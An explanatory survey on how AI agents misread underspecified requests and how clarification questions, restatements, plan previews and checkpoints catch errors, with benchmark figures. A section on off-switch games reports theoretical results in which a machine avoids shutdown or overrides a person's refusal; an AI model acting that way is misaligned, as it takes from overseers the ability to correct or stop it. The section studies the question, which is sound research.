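# Checking what an AI model took the task to be, and checking whether its result is right

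## The reading of a request and the result of the work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, querying a database or running code, and chooses each action itself. People usually describe the task in a sentence or two of ordinary language. The agent has to work out what the person wants and then do it, and it can fail at either stage. The usual safeguard is to inspect the finished work. Another is to have the agent show how it interprets the request before it starts, while the person can still easily correct a misunderstanding.

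*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. Suppose the user is a sales manager who asks the agent to "Prepare the Q1 sales report", and the company's fiscal year (the year it uses for its accounts) begins on 1 July. The manager wants a report on July to September, but the agent produces one on January to March.

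Every calculation in that report can be right. The agent may have used the correct sales table and left out the cancelled orders, and the regions may add up to the national total. An accountant would find no mistake, but the manager still could not use the report. Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, call this "fake success", in which the agent seems to complete the goal but misses what the user wanted.

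### Intent, request, reading, plan and result

The manager's *intent* is what the manager wants done, whether or not the request mentions it. Here the manager wants sales for July to September, presumably in a form the company's directors can use. The *request* is the few words the manager typed. The agent's *reading* is what it takes the task to be, which covers the goal, the objects to act on, the limits and what counts as done. Its *plan* is the steps it intends to take to carry out the task as it understands it, and the *result* is the finished report.

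A *misreading* is a mismatch between the reading and the intent. An *execution error* is a failure to carry out a task that the agent read correctly. If the agent had understood that the manager meant July to September but left out September because a file failed to load, that would be an execution error. Anyone who recomputed the totals from the sales records would find it. Recomputing does not expose a misreading when the checker takes the period from the report's heading, because the heading contains the same mistake. Software tests that an agent writes for its own code also miss misreadings, because they test the code against the agent's reading.

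The two failures can produce identical reports. An agent might understand that the manager means fiscal quarters but still group the sales with the database's built-in quarter function, which typically counts from January. The manager would receive the same January-to-March table as before. To tell which failure occurred, someone would have to check the record of the run to see what the agent took the task to be. Qian and colleagues score the two separately in their tests of agents. They score "instruction understanding" from the conversation with the user, by whether the agent notices that a task is vague and recovers the missing details. They score "instruction execution" by comparing the agent's work on the vague task with its work on the clarified one.

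A model that misreads a request may not be to blame. "Q1" fits both periods equally well, and a new employee could easily have made the same choice.

### Four kinds of missing information

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out something the agent needs to choose the right action. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, where a request has several valid interpretations and each leads to a complete answer. The two are hard to separate in the manager's request, where "Q1" is ambiguous because the request doesn't give the dates.

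Pu and colleagues studied where agents failed on 33 office tasks from a benchmark that simulates a software company, and sorted the missing information into four kinds. Applied to the sales report, they look like this:

| Kind | What is unclear | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, and what counts as finished | A spreadsheet, or a two-page summary for the directors? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | The sales table, or the invoice table? |
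| Constraint | Rules, limits and methods | Figures in thousands, or in full? |
| Context | Terms, conventions and background that insiders know | When does the company's year begin? |

The four kinds differ in how much an agent can work out on its own. Gulati and colleagues, who use the same four to measure how long into a run an answer remains useful, describe some runs in detail. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, the agents listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found the right one by trial and error, which took extra steps. When a request asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, all three models produced JSON, a format meant for programs, although the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets open directly. When the researchers removed the instruction to give a budget report's figures in thousands, the agents produced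 reports that were correct but in plain units, because nothing in the data indicated that the user wanted thousands. The manager's agent may be better placed, since it could open last year's Q1 report, if that is in the same folder, and see which months it covers.

It is debatable whether the fiscal quarter is a constraint or context. Pu and colleagues list time ranges such as "Q1 2024" under constraint and a company's terminology and conventions under context, and the manager's "Q1" is both a time range and a company convention. The scheme works better as a list of places to look for a gap than as a set of separate categories. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, has a similar list, recommending that a request include a goal, context, constraints and a "done when". In this list, the files to use come under context, and the test of completion has its own heading.

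Another problem with "Q1" is that it looks complete. Pu and colleagues compared several ways of spoiling a well-specified request. In one task, the original asked for header cells in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. One version deleted the colour, and another asked for "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 candidate variants of office tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the tasks when the information was deleted, but on only 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced it. Generic phrases such as "an appropriate color" did little more harm than deletion, with a success rate of 27.5%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague reference often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a gap may alert it that something is missing. The figures come from one model and one benchmark, but they fit the manager's case. An agent has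 less reason to check which period to cover when the request includes "Q1" than when it is only to "prepare the sales report".

### A question, a restatement and a plan

An agent has three main ways to show how it interpreted a request. It can ask a *clarification question* for the user to answer. It can offer a *restatement* of the request in its own words for the user to confirm. Or it can give a *plan preview*, which lists the steps it intends to take, for the user to approve or edit.

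A good clarification question for the sales report is easy to write. In sessions that Gulati and colleagues recorded, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked, "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", which the manager can answer in one word. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to ask broader questions, such as "Could you clarify what format you'd like the output in?" An answer to that would not have settled which quarter the manager meant. A model can only ask about an ambiguity it has detected. An agent that assumes Q1 means January to March will either ask nothing or ask about something else, and the manager may well take the absence of a question as a sign that the request was clear.

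The main advantage of a restatement is that the agent gives its reading of the request even when it has no doubts. But a restatement can still leave a misreading hidden. Suppose the agent writes, "You want a report on Q1 sales, by region, compared with Q1 last year." The manager takes "Q1" to mean July to September and confirms, and the agent treats the confirmation as approval of January to March. A restatement exposes a misreading only if it is more specific than the request at the point where the two readings differ. "Sales from 1 January to 31 March" would have exposed this one.

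An example from Qian and colleagues shows how a restatement can clarify one part of a request and leave another unclear. To generate training conversations, they had one copy of GPT-4 play a user and another play an assistant. The user wants the best yoga class in "my city". The assistant asks which city, then what "best" means, and summarises that the user wants a 5-star hot yoga class in San Francisco. The summary replaces "my city" with a name and includes hot yoga, which the user mentioned without being asked. But it repeats "5-star" from the user's answer without specifying whose ratings to use.

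A plan preview for the report might have the agent load the sales table, remove cancelled orders, group the rest by quarter and region, compute the change on the previous year and write a page of commentary. The plan is sound but it is for the wrong task, and a reader checking whether the steps will work has no reason to question any of them. If the agent had written out the filter, "order date from 1 January to 31 March", the error would be visible, but only as a detail in the middle of a list. Unlike questions and restatements, plans can reveal some execution errors in advance. For example, a manager who knows that refunds are in a separate table might notice that no step subtracts them.

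All three give the user the *stated reading*, which is the agent's report of how it read the request. The agent may act on a different reading. For example, the agent with the built-in quarter function could have said it would use fiscal quarters, without intending to deceive, and still delivered calendar quarters.

### Why long runs make results harder to check

The sales manager can at least recognise a wrong report on sight. Much of the interest in checking readings comes from work where the user cannot. This is the subject of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not do or judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight, where the limit was people's time. For Bowman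 and colleagues in 2022, the problem was supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, so people's competence was a limit too. Both can be in short supply during a long agent run. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervision becomes difficult when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. The finished product also hides most of the choices that went into it. One figure in the sales report may depend on a dozen choices about which rows to keep, but the page shows only the figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most companies that deploy agents can afford.

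Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, distinguish a "specification gap", where users cannot fully state what they want, from a "verification gap", where they cannot efficiently validate what they get. Most established methods address the verification gap. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Zhou and colleagues object that this help comes late in a long task, when the model's approach is already hard to reverse, and they want ambiguity resolved before execution. They test their own method by "sandwiching", in which a non-expert supervises the model and an expert scores the outcome. Their argument for resolving ambiguity early is persuasive where a wrong start spoils everything after it, as with the sales report. It is less persuasive where the ambiguity only emerges during the work,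 because there was nothing to ask about at the start.

### What current agents offer

The makers of coding and research agents already provide some of these checks, though often as an option. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a plan mode in which the model explores the files and writes a plan, and in most sessions cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can let the agent carry out the plan, approve the plan but review each edit, or send it back with changes. Anthropic also gives the model a tool for asking the user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, with two to four options each. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, cannot use this tool. OpenAI's guide describes a similar plan mode for Codex and suggests that users with only a rough idea ask the agent to interview them. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*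 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode in which Google's command-line agent also asks about goals and proposes a strategy before it can change the user's files.

Research agents, which search many sources and write a report, vary more. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can review and edit a proposed plan before the search begins, and the model may also ask questions. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes plan review as a setting called collaborative planning. Unless the developer turns it on, the agent starts work at once.

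Defaults matter because a user who does not suspect a misreading has little reason to switch on a check for one. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in "auto mode", which encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. This review is a sensible guard against deleting a directory, but it would allow the calendar-quarter query, since running that query is well within what the manager asked for.

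### What the evidence has to show

Whether agents should routinely show their reading depends on three things that the sales report cannot settle.

One question is how often agents fail because they misread the task. If they usually understand their tasks but carry them out badly, checking how they read the task will catch few failures. Misreadings are hard to count because a misreading and a mistake in the work can produce the same wrong result, so someone has to reconstruct what the agent took the task to be.

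Another question is how well people catch a misreading when an agent shows it to them. The manager who confirms "Q1" without noticing the misreading gains nothing from the check. Real users may approve plans they have barely read, or may not know their own requirements well enough to notice that a plan is wrong.

The last is how much trouble asking would save or cause. Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it holds up the work while the agent waits, and too many questions wear away the user's trust. These apply to clear requests as well as unclear ones. Finding a misreading afterwards is sometimes little trouble. A manager who opens the finished report and sees "January" at the top of the first column can have it redone in a few minutes. If the figures have already gone to the directors, a question at the start would have been less trouble.

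## When a check before work begins repays its cost

The sales manager's agent can take a minute of the manager's time to ask about "Q1", or it can guess. Decision theorists compare these options using the *value of information*, which is how much better the outcome is likely to be if the agent chooses after hearing the answer instead of before. A question is worth asking when that gain outweighs the burden on the person.

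Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent assigns a 60% probability to calendar quarters and 40% to fiscal quarters, and that a report on the wrong quarter wastes 30 minutes of the manager's time. Guessing calendar quarters would waste 12 minutes on average. A one-minute question with a reliable answer would prevent that, for an average saving of 11 minutes. If the agent had already opened last year's report and was 98% sure, guessing would waste only 36 seconds on average, which is less time than the question takes.

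*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that an agent can apply as it works. For each candidate question, the agent estimates how likely each answer is and how good its best action would be after hearing it. It averages those values, weighted by likelihood, and subtracts the value of its best action without asking. It asks only if the difference exceeds a fixed penalty per question. The rule accounts for the stakes as well as the ambiguity. In one example, an agent kept asking questions for longer when a right answer was a medical diagnosis worth 10 points than when it was an animal's name worth 1.

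Uncertainty alone is not a reason for an agent to ask a question. An agent preparing the sales report may be more uncertain about which of eight fonts to use than about which of two quarters to cover, but the manager may not care about the font. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, because the answer may not matter to the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test that directly measures how much the answer matters. An operator knows facts that the agent needs for a plan, and an optimisation program computes how much worse the plan could be if each fact stays unknown. The test also includes control facts that do not affect the plan.

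The rule depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Dong and colleagues found that it matched or beat hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that deducted 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The agent using the rule presumably overestimated how much its questions would help.

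Asking first is also less valuable when the person can easily correct the work afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent compares asking a question with acting and being corrected later. In a question-answering test with simulated users, the agent asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer than when the first answer was final. The other methods they tested asked more questions.

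### Asking, acting or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected value of acting is *p* times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − *p*) times the value of an unwanted one, and the same sum works for the other two options. These values are invented:

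| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 37.5%, ask when it is between 37.5% and 87.5%, and act above that. If the user is busy and a needless question is worth only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 50% and 83%. Horvitz describes other reasons the threshold for acting can shift. It rises when the user is absorbed in something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because the user loses more if the program fails to help.

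An agent with an explicit request can seldom do nothing, so it mainly needs to know how confident it must be to act without asking. It should be more confident before emailing figures to the directors than before saving a draft. Pu and colleagues tried to convey the burden of answering questions by telling an agent either that the user was available for questions or that the user was very busy. The agent gained more from each question when it was told the user was very busy.

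Horvitz also suggests doing less, but doing it correctly, when the goal is uncertain. If LookOut could not identify a day for the meeting, it showed the user the whole week. The sales agent could likewise put both quarters in the report, which would add some columns but avoid the need to ask.

### Choosing a useful question

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied which question to ask. In their example, someone on an Ubuntu forum wants help configuring environment variables. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is useful, but asking the make of their wifi card is not, because the answer would not change the advice. Asking whether they have one exact version, kernel and processor type is too narrow, because a "no" would rule out very little. GPT-5.2's question about whether Q1 was fiscal or calendar was also specific, but its two options covered the likely answers,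 so either reply would have settled the matter.

Rao and Daumé rank questions about a post by their *expected value of perfect information*. For each possible answer, they multiply its probability by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, and sum the products. The formula has no term for the burden of asking, so we can use it to choose the best question but not to decide whether to ask it.

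The researchers collected 77,097 forum posts, each with a clarification question and its answer. They trained their model on about 80% of these and tested it on 500 of the others, with ten candidate questions for each post. For 27.7% of the test posts, the model's top choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best. Random choice did this for 17.5% of posts, and a comparable neural network without the expected-value calculation did it for 25.2%. When the researchers removed the question originally asked on the forum from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant.

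The experts rarely agreed on the single best question. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be acceptable to the other. Several questions are often good enough, so an agent may not need to find the best one.

### A small model of checking the reading

An agent can restate the task or preview its plan every time, even when it has no doubts. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when this is worthwhile.

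The agent misreads a task with probability *m*, and a misread task always fails. It fails at a correctly read task with probability *e*. Without a check, its success rate is (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*). Checking the reading catches and corrects a share *d* of misreadings, but it also spoils a share *f* of correct readings, for instance when the person "corrects" a sound plan, a harm that experiments on plan review have measured. The check changes the success rate by

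*d·m·*(1 − *e*) − *f·*(1 − *m*)*·*(1 − *e*).

The first term counts tasks that the agent misread but carries out properly once the check has corrected the misreading. The second counts tasks that would have succeeded if the check had not interfered.

| *m* | *e* | *d* | *f* | Failures without check | Failures with check | A one-minute check pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
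| 20% | 30% | 80% | 0 | 44% | 32.8% | about 9 minutes |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 0 | 24% | 8.8% | about 7 minutes |
| 5% | 30% | 80% | 5% | 33.5% | 34.0% | never pays |

In the first row, the check prevents 11.2 failures in every 100 tasks. A hundred checks take 100 minutes, so each failure must waste about 9 minutes for the checks to save as much time as they take. In the last row, the check causes slightly more failures than it prevents, because there are 19 correct readings it could spoil for every misreading it could catch.

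The check helps only if *d·m* is greater than *f·*(1 − *m*). The execution error rate *e* does not affect this condition, because (1 − *e*) multiplies both sides and cancels. If the agent misreads 20% of tasks and the check catches 80% of those misreadings, the check does net harm only when it spoils more than 20% of correct readings. If the agent misreads only 5% of tasks and the check still catches 80% of the misreadings, that limit falls to about 4%. Whether the check helps therefore depends heavily on *m*, which researchers have estimated from recorded sessions and failure audits.

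The execution error rate does affect the size of the gain, because correcting a misreading is of little use if the agent then does the work wrong. Checking the reading therefore becomes more valuable as agents get better at execution, provided that they go on misreading tasks as often. Checking only vague requests would save time and raise *m* among the tasks checked, but it could miss requests such as the manager's, where "Q1" looks complete.

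### Checking the result instead

Suppose the manager inspects the finished report and finds half of all failures, whatever their cause. The manager explains what is wrong, and the agent's second attempt succeeds 70% of the time. With *m* at 20% and *e* at 30%, this repairs 15.4 failures in every 100 tasks and lowers the failure rate from 44% to 28.6%.

That is better than the 32.8% from checking the agent's reading of the task, but inspecting a report usually takes longer than confirming a sentence. If the inspection takes ten minutes, it saves time only when a failure would waste more than about 65 minutes. The threshold is higher if we count the time for second attempts, which the agent would have to make on 22 of every 100 tasks.

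Which check is better depends on how visible failures are in the finished work and how long inspection takes. In this example, checking the result prevents more failures only if it finds more than about 36% of them. A manager may easily find that share of failures in a one-page table that has months at the top, but not in a large program. Automated tests can make inspection quick, but tests that an agent writes from its own reading of the task will repeat any misreading.

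Even a check that caught every misreading and spoiled no correct reading would leave the execution error rate *e* unchanged, so the agent would still fail at 30% of tasks. Doing both checks would reduce failures to 21.3%, assuming the manager still finds half of those that remain after the first. The second check removes fewer failures than it would alone, because there are fewer left to find.

### Checks in the middle of a run

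A person can also check a long task at several points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where those checks should go. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including travel planning, image editing and a cooking game. Most of the eight followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the output was right and, if it was wrong, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning. They then *corrected* the first error by telling the agent what to change, and the agent *redid* the work from there.

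The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected time for this cycle. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the output at step *j*;
- the probability that every step since *i* is right, times the expected time to finish from *j*;
- for each step *m* where the first error could be, the probability of that error times the time to diagnose it, correct it, redo steps *m* to *j*, and finish from the last correct step, *m* − 1.

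The calculation is recursive because the time to finish from any step depends on where the later checks are placed. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best next check for each step.

In the researchers' five-step example, the agent carries out the steps correctly with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. The best schedule for a run without errors has checks after steps 2 and 5. The first check covers the two least reliable steps, and the other three are reliable enough to share the second. Excluding the time to type corrections, the calculated expected time is 7.5 units for this schedule, 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. For a simulated 16-step task, the calculated schedule had checks after nearly every step when the agent got each step right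 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when it got each step right 99% of the time.

The researchers then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game. When participants checked on the model's schedule, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks added 4.5% to the time. Of the 48 participants, 39 said they preferred the intermediate checks.

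These checks inspect partial results rather than the agent's interpretation of the task. The researchers also staged the agent's errors, modelling them on failures they had seen in real agents. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock, which is an execution error if it understood the shopping list. The large saving from catching early errors suggests that catching a misreading of the task before the first step could save even more, but the experiment did not test that.

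The test conditions also favoured frequent checks. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, whereas at the model's success rates about a third of runs would have none. In the model, people also notice any error at a checkpoint, but the eight people observed earlier failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

### Why an uncertain machine has reason to defer

Theorists have used models called *assistance games* to ask whether a machine would have its own reason to accept a check. In these games, a person and a machine act in a shared setting and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but the machine starts out unsure what that is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with training a model on people's ratings of single replies, which discourages clarifying questions because the model has to produce a highly rated reply immediately.

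*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The proposal resembles a one-step plan preview.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, and the gain of 8 over booking without asking is the value of the information in her answer.

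Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse in expectation by waiting for a person's decision if the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain what the person wants has reason to defer only if the person always chooses correctly. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also find that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

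The argument also depends on the person's answers being reliable. Neth changes the example so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking. In the original example, where Rob is much less sure, asking remains better until her answers mislead him about 31% of the time. A machine thus has less reason to ask the more confident it is, even when it has misread the task and a restatement could expose the mistake.

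The underlying theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, is that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. It assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions, and also points out that learning a person's answer is different from deferring to it. Rob could hear Alice refuse, conclude that she had made a mistake, and book the hotel anyway.

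Other versions of the game relax different assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that a machine with information the person lacks sometimes avoids shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. This resembles a long agent run, where the agent has read files that the manager has never opened.

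These results are about idealised decision-makers, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to their decision rules. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closer to such a rule by having a language model explicitly estimate the values of asking and acting. On simulated household tasks, their agent satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences when it had examples to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, apparently because the models used the extra computation to improve their answers to the request as they had read it.

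## Tests of clarification questions with simulated users

Researchers can directly measure how much the answer to a question helps an agent do a task. They take a task that agents can solve, remove a fact from the request, and give the fact to a *simulated user*, a language model or script that answers the agent's questions. The agent then attempts the full request, the incomplete request with nobody to ask, and the incomplete request with questions allowed. Its success rate usually falls when the fact is missing, and the researchers measure how much of that loss the agent recovers by asking.

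Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, built a test of this kind from 500 reports of problems in open-source Python projects. Each report comes with automated tests to check whether a fix works. GPT-4o summarized each report, keeping the general problem but leaving out details an engineer would need. GPT-4o also played the person who filed the report. It answered questions from the full text, or replied that it did not have the information if the text had no answer.

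The simulated user can also be a script. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. If the agent asks about the order of a list, the script replies "Sort it descending". A script gives every agent the same answers, which makes the scores easier to compare.

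### How much of the loss questions recover

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the missing information without making it ask, to estimate the most that clarification questions could achieve. The model solved 89.02% of the clarified problems and 8.94% of the ambiguous ones. Problems with a vague term were the hardest, at 6.71%, which fits the earlier finding that a vague phrase does more harm than a deletion. Missing information probably lowers success much less on ordinary requests, because a short programming puzzle without its goal leaves the model little to work from.

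In *Ambig-SWE*, the agents had to get the information themselves, although the prompt told them that the user had hidden details and required them to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These percentages overstate how much the questions help, because an agent that asked nothing would also solve some of the tasks. A better measure is the share of the lost performance that the agent recovers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, ran a related experiment in which a separate model asks all its questions before a coding agent starts work. On 250 incomplete reports, the agent solved 22.4% without questions, 36.8% with questions from a model trained to ask them, and 41.6% with the full reports. With the questions,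 the agent reached 88% of its full-report score but recovered only 75% of the loss (14.4 of 19.2 points).

The next table applies the same measure to results that Pu and colleagues report for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose among many software tools. Here the agents decided for themselves whether to ask clarification questions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

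| Agent | Incomplete request | With questions allowed | Full request | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 87% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 93% | 43% |

So questions recovered roughly half of the loss or somewhat more. The loss would be smaller on a random sample of tasks, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three leading models had each solved with the full request, and chose half of the incomplete versions from those that agents had always failed.

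They removed one fact from some requests and two from others. When the models couldn't ask questions, two missing facts did more harm than one. When they could, four of the five models did slightly better on the requests missing two facts. Opus 4.5, for example, solved 80.6% of those and 73.7% of the requests missing one. The groups are small and this may be chance, but we would expect this result if a request missing two facts looks more obviously incomplete.

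Agents that seldom ask clarification questions recover little performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and its score stayed at 79%.

### When the answer arrives

An answer may help less if it comes late, because the agent has already built on its guess. Gulati and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing fact at different points in the run. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks, and also ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the MCP-Atlas tasks. The agents could not ask questions. They received a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages were based on the average length of that model's runs on the full request.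 For comparison, the researchers also ran the full request and the incomplete request with no message. They ran every combination of model, task and condition three times, for a total of over 6,000 runs.

Their predictions come from a simple model. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing fact. The value of learning the fact at that point is then limited by

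VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*)),

where VOI(0) is its value at the start. Suppose that knowing the fact from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the fact, learning it now can add at most 20. Gulati and colleagues expected *C* to rise quickly for goals, which shape everything the agent does, and more slowly for inputs, which matter only to the steps that use the data.

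The inequality assumes that the agent cannot undo what it has done. That is true of an email to the directors, but the sales agent could quickly rerun a database query with new dates. Gulati and colleagues also did not measure *C* directly, so their results test the predictions about timing, not the inequality.

The table gives their results for MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro. Each figure is the share of task–model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

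| Missing information | Pairs | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
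| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned a missing goal 10% of the way through a run, after the first or second of its 6 to 20 actions, did almost as well as one given the full request. At 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and at 70% the agent did no better than one that never learned the goal. The value of learning a missing input fell more slowly, perhaps because agents can often find the right file or table by looking. The MCP-Atlas results for constraints don't show whether timing matters, because agents did equally badly with the full request. On SWE-Bench Pro, the value of learning a constraint declined slowly but never disappeared.

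Gulati and colleagues claim more in their abstract than these figures support. They write that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, but it still had about a quarter of its value at 30% on MCP-Atlas and more than half at 90% on SWE-Bench Pro. They also write that waiting past the middle of a run is worse than never asking, whatever the type of information. On MCP-Atlas, a late answer about an input was worse than no answer (25% against 33%), but on SWE-Bench Pro even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints were better than no answer.

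The groups are also small. With 18 pairs, 78% is 14 successes and 50% is 9, so the steep fall for goals is a difference of five pairs. On office tasks from TheAgentCompany, agents with a missing goal did about equally badly no matter when they learned it. Even with the full request, they succeeded on only 20% of those pairs, which left little room for a difference. The models largely did well on the same combinations of task and timing, and Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the timing effects come from the tasks. However, the same pattern would appear if some tasks were simply harder than others.

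Late answers waste work. On the office tasks, when the answer came 90% of the way through, 21.7% of the actions taken before it had no counterpart in a run that had the full request from the start. When the answer came 10% of the way through, that share was zero. Some of the unmatched actions may still have been useful exploration.

An agent can't always ask everything at the start either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks whose gaps emerge as the agent works. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick, and other gaps appear only once the agent sees the tables. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A restatement or plan written before any exploration would presumably miss many of the same gaps.

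### Why more questions can stop helping

In the experiments by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share the user could answer fell. They count a question as answerable if the full report contains the information and the incomplete one does not. A user can usually answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the middleware execution order?"

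The trained model asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1, yet the coding agent solved 36.8% of the reports with the trained model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. That is a difference of three reports in 250, so the two were about equally useful. The trained model asked about the error itself in 26.4% of its questions, for instance by requesting a screenshot, while GPT-5 did so in 10.2%. In a separate analysis of 700 runs, information about the error was most strongly associated with success, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

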